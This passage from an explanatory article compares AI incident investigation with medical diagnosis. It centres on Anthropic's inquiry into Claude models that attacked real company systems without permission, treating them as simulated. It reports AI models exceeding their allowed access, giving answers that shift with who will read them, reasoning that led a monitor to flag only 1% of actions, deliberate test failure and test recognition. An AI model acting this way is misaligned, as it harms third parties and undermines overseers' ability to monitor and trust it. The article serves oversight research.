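Neither an honest mistake nor knowing disregard explains these results very well. An honestly mistaken model should have become more careful as the evidence grew stronger, and one that fully accepted the harm should have ignored even the plain statement. Mythos 5 seems to have acted as if the danger didn't matter as long as it could find an innocent interpretation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints of hidden doubt, producing descriptions of something real at 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic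 considers this weak evidence because the tools can invent things.

The other two models responded to different evidence. The last column of the table gives the closest of the three explanations, though Anthropic itself doesn't use them.

| Model | Little or no effect | Large effect | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | A plain statement that it was real | Between honest mistake and knowing disregard |
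| An internal research model | A real company's name (stopped in 5.5% of reruns) | A statement that the target was real, inserted into its reasoning (100%) | Honest mistake, sustained by biased reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business (it still engaged the target in 67% of reruns, against 69% before) | A notice that access was forbidden (23%) | Honest mistake about permission, made carelessly |

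Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. An investigator who checked only whether each model recognised the target as real would have judged Opus 4.7 the worst offender. Opus 4.7 looks better when the investigator also checks whether it believed it had permission, although it almost never considered whether it did.

The specification was also incomplete, because none of the prompts stated which systems the models could attack. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the company reminded it of the limits immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three more steps came between the reminder and the test. A better instruction at the start would probably have helped, but the run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and the model's own recent activity could evidently influence it more than what it had read earlier.

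The revised diagnosis matters because biased reasoning calls for changes to training, in addition to the better isolation from the internet that an operational failure requires. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks that taught appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

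### Was the first diagnosis premature closure?

The July report resembles premature closure in medicine. The configuration error and the models' statements together formed a complete explanation, and Anthropic published it before running the experiments that might have contradicted it. Anthropic now acknowledges that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

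The comparison is loose, though. Doctors who close a case prematurely usually stop looking, but Anthropic kept investigating and revised its diagnosis within six weeks. It says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and waiting for a complete diagnosis would have delayed a warning that others could use. The first diagnosis was also partly right, since the attacks could not have happened without the configuration error.

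There is also no reference standard to prove that the September diagnosis is correct. Anyone who reads the July report after the September one may judge it with hindsight, as reviewers of medical errors often do. Anthropic was also judging its own models both times. By September it had signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

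### What investigators can do with a model but not with a patient

An investigator can return hundreds of copies of a model to the moment before a failure and change one fact, or even what the copies believe, which a doctor can't do with a patient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a model contrasting beliefs to measure how strongly it seeks reward.

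Reruns mostly use computer time, so running them probably costs less than having an expert read transcripts. But the expert still has to design the experiment, and Singh, Kroiz and colleagues rarely got an edit right the first time. They would change one thing, read the new transcripts, and discover that the model had interpreted the change differently than they intended or that the edit had altered something else. An investigator should include those hours when estimating how much work a test will take.

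Reruns also show what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it did on one occasion. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

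*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites research that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. Reconstruction is also limited because a live website may have changed or may be unsafe to contact again. Anthropic had another Claude model imitate the replies in its longer reruns, and an unrealistic imitation could change the result. Anthropic also kept the earlier part of each transcript, so some reruns may show a model continuing bad behaviour that it would not have started.

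### Answers that change with the question

Investigators can also interview the model, but its answers vary with the wording and the audience. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The evidence was the same both times, so at least some of the answers depended on who would see them.

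The model's answers also depended on when it was asked, so an interview at a single point could have supported almost any diagnosis. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems, but that share fell to about 15% within 200 actions. When the company challenged the model to explain why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

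Pressing a model for the answer the investigator expects can mislead in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.7 initially claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers. When the company asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. The follow-up may have helped the model recognize its error or shown it which answer the investigator wanted. The effect of the notice forbidding access is more convincing because the notice changed the model's actions.

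The chain of thought isn't fully reliable either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of models' behaviour by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. It found that the chain of thought of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sometimes omitted important parts of a decision and sometimes gave the wrong cause.

A model's chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The expert who reads the coding agent's transcript might make the same mistake, which is another reason to have a second expert judge only the actions.

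Visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. AISI still doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning. The error rate of transcript reviews could therefore rise with each new model, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

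### Models that recognise a test

Doctors face a related problem in malingering, when a person fakes or exaggerates symptoms for gain, such as compensation. Psychologists sometimes test for it with easy memory questions that have two possible answers. Someone who remembered nothing would get about half right by guessing. They would score 17 or less out of 50 less than 2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. But knowing that a failure was deliberate isn't enough to identify the motive. DeepSeek R1 failed its arithmetic test on purpose, apparently because it thought that the user wanted it to.

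The comparison with malingering is imperfect because malingerers usually fake illness, while the main worry about a model is that it will hide misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, whereas alignment evaluations must determine whether it will actually misbehave. A model that recognises the evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse, like the Gemini models that deliberately played along with a test.

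As a precaution, investigators commonly check whether the model mentions being tested. In the funding email experiments, Kimi K2.5 did so in under 10% of runs and behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues excluded these runs from their analysis. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the remaining runs could be affected too. Researchers at Anthropic took the same precaution in another set of audits and acknowledged that it was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

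Even when a model writes about being tested, the meaning can be unclear. In one example from OpenAI, a model speculated in detail about how a program might score its answer. The model referred to both an evaluation and a training environment, so the researchers couldn't clearly tell whether it had recognised a test or was trying to earn a reward in training.

Test recognition also limits what Anthropic could learn about its newer models. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The experiment therefore shows that the newer models are less willing than Mythos 5 to cause harm in this simulation, but not how often they would do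 so on the real internet.

### Objections to diagnosing motives

Some researchers doubt that these investigations reveal motives at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that both fields have attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes, and described mental states without enough justification, according to the summary by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues in *Position* (2026).

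Gupta and colleagues add more technical objections. The same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a trained habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal. Many studies lack the control experiments that would separate these causes, in effect skipping the differential diagnosis, so they can't justify concluding that the model has a real internal goal.

They also distrust AI graders, which most of these investigations use to classify thousands of answers. When they re-scored the same answers with different graders and cutoffs, the share classed as misaligned varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. In one deception benchmark that reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, they found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide what was true. High agreement between graders and people therefore doesn't guarantee that either is measuring deception.

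Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all of their decisions by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is always too strict affects both conditions. By this reasoning, the rise from 13% to 27% for private questions is more informative than either figure alone. This reasoning is weaker if the edit also affects the grader, for example if a transcript with more signs of reality leads the grader to read an ambiguous answer as an admission.

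Investigators also reply that by "motive" they mean only a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations, whether or not the model has anything like human wishes. On this view, the claim that Kimi K2 Thinking avoids effort is a prediction that it will take fewer shortcuts when there is less work, which experiments can test. This is a good answer for general tendencies, but a claim of knowing disregard is harder to defend this way because it depends on what the system recognised on a particular occasion. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

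The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Gupta and colleagues don't object to research on human-like failures as long as the evidence matches the strength of each claim. One of their main examples comes from the kind of investigation described here, in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that models that seemed to resist being shut down were largely confused about their instructions. The dispute over o3 shows that the same standard should apply when investigators conclude that a model was merely confused.

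A company can sometimes choose a remedy without knowing the model's motive. If a notice about permission reliably stops the behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7, the company knows the notice works in that situation, whatever the model believed. The motive matters more when the company has to predict behaviour in situations it hasn't tested.

### Where people came into these investigations

In these cases, people mostly read transcripts, designed experiments and checked samples of the graders' work, but the follow-up questions went to the models. In the artificial tests, the researchers had written the tasks themselves, so they already knew what the imaginary user wanted and didn't need to ask.

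The Anthropic incidents gave investigators more opportunity to question people. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the prompts did not state the limits. In September, Anthropic was still unsure whether the partner had intended Mythos 5's approach to be a solution to the exercise. The people who wrote it could probably have answered this quickly, and their answer would help distinguish an incomplete specification from the other causes. The agreement with METR also lets its investigators question Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

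None of these investigations reports a prior probability for each explanation, a price for an expert's time, or a threshold for ending the inquiry. Anthropic did use a cheap test before a more expensive one when it searched for further incidents. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but with only four known incidents, the true sensitivity could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for either stage.

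In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, the tool asks the user whether to approve the action, so the user can stop it before it does harm. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, so the user might never have been asked about that model's actions. Anthropic doesn't explain why it fixed the threshold at three, and the best number would depend on how much harm the next action could do.

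Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. During training, it penalized the version it later released for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and it left out some of the tasks that taught the model to stop when it was blocked. Employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but it doesn't report whether the penalty contributed too.
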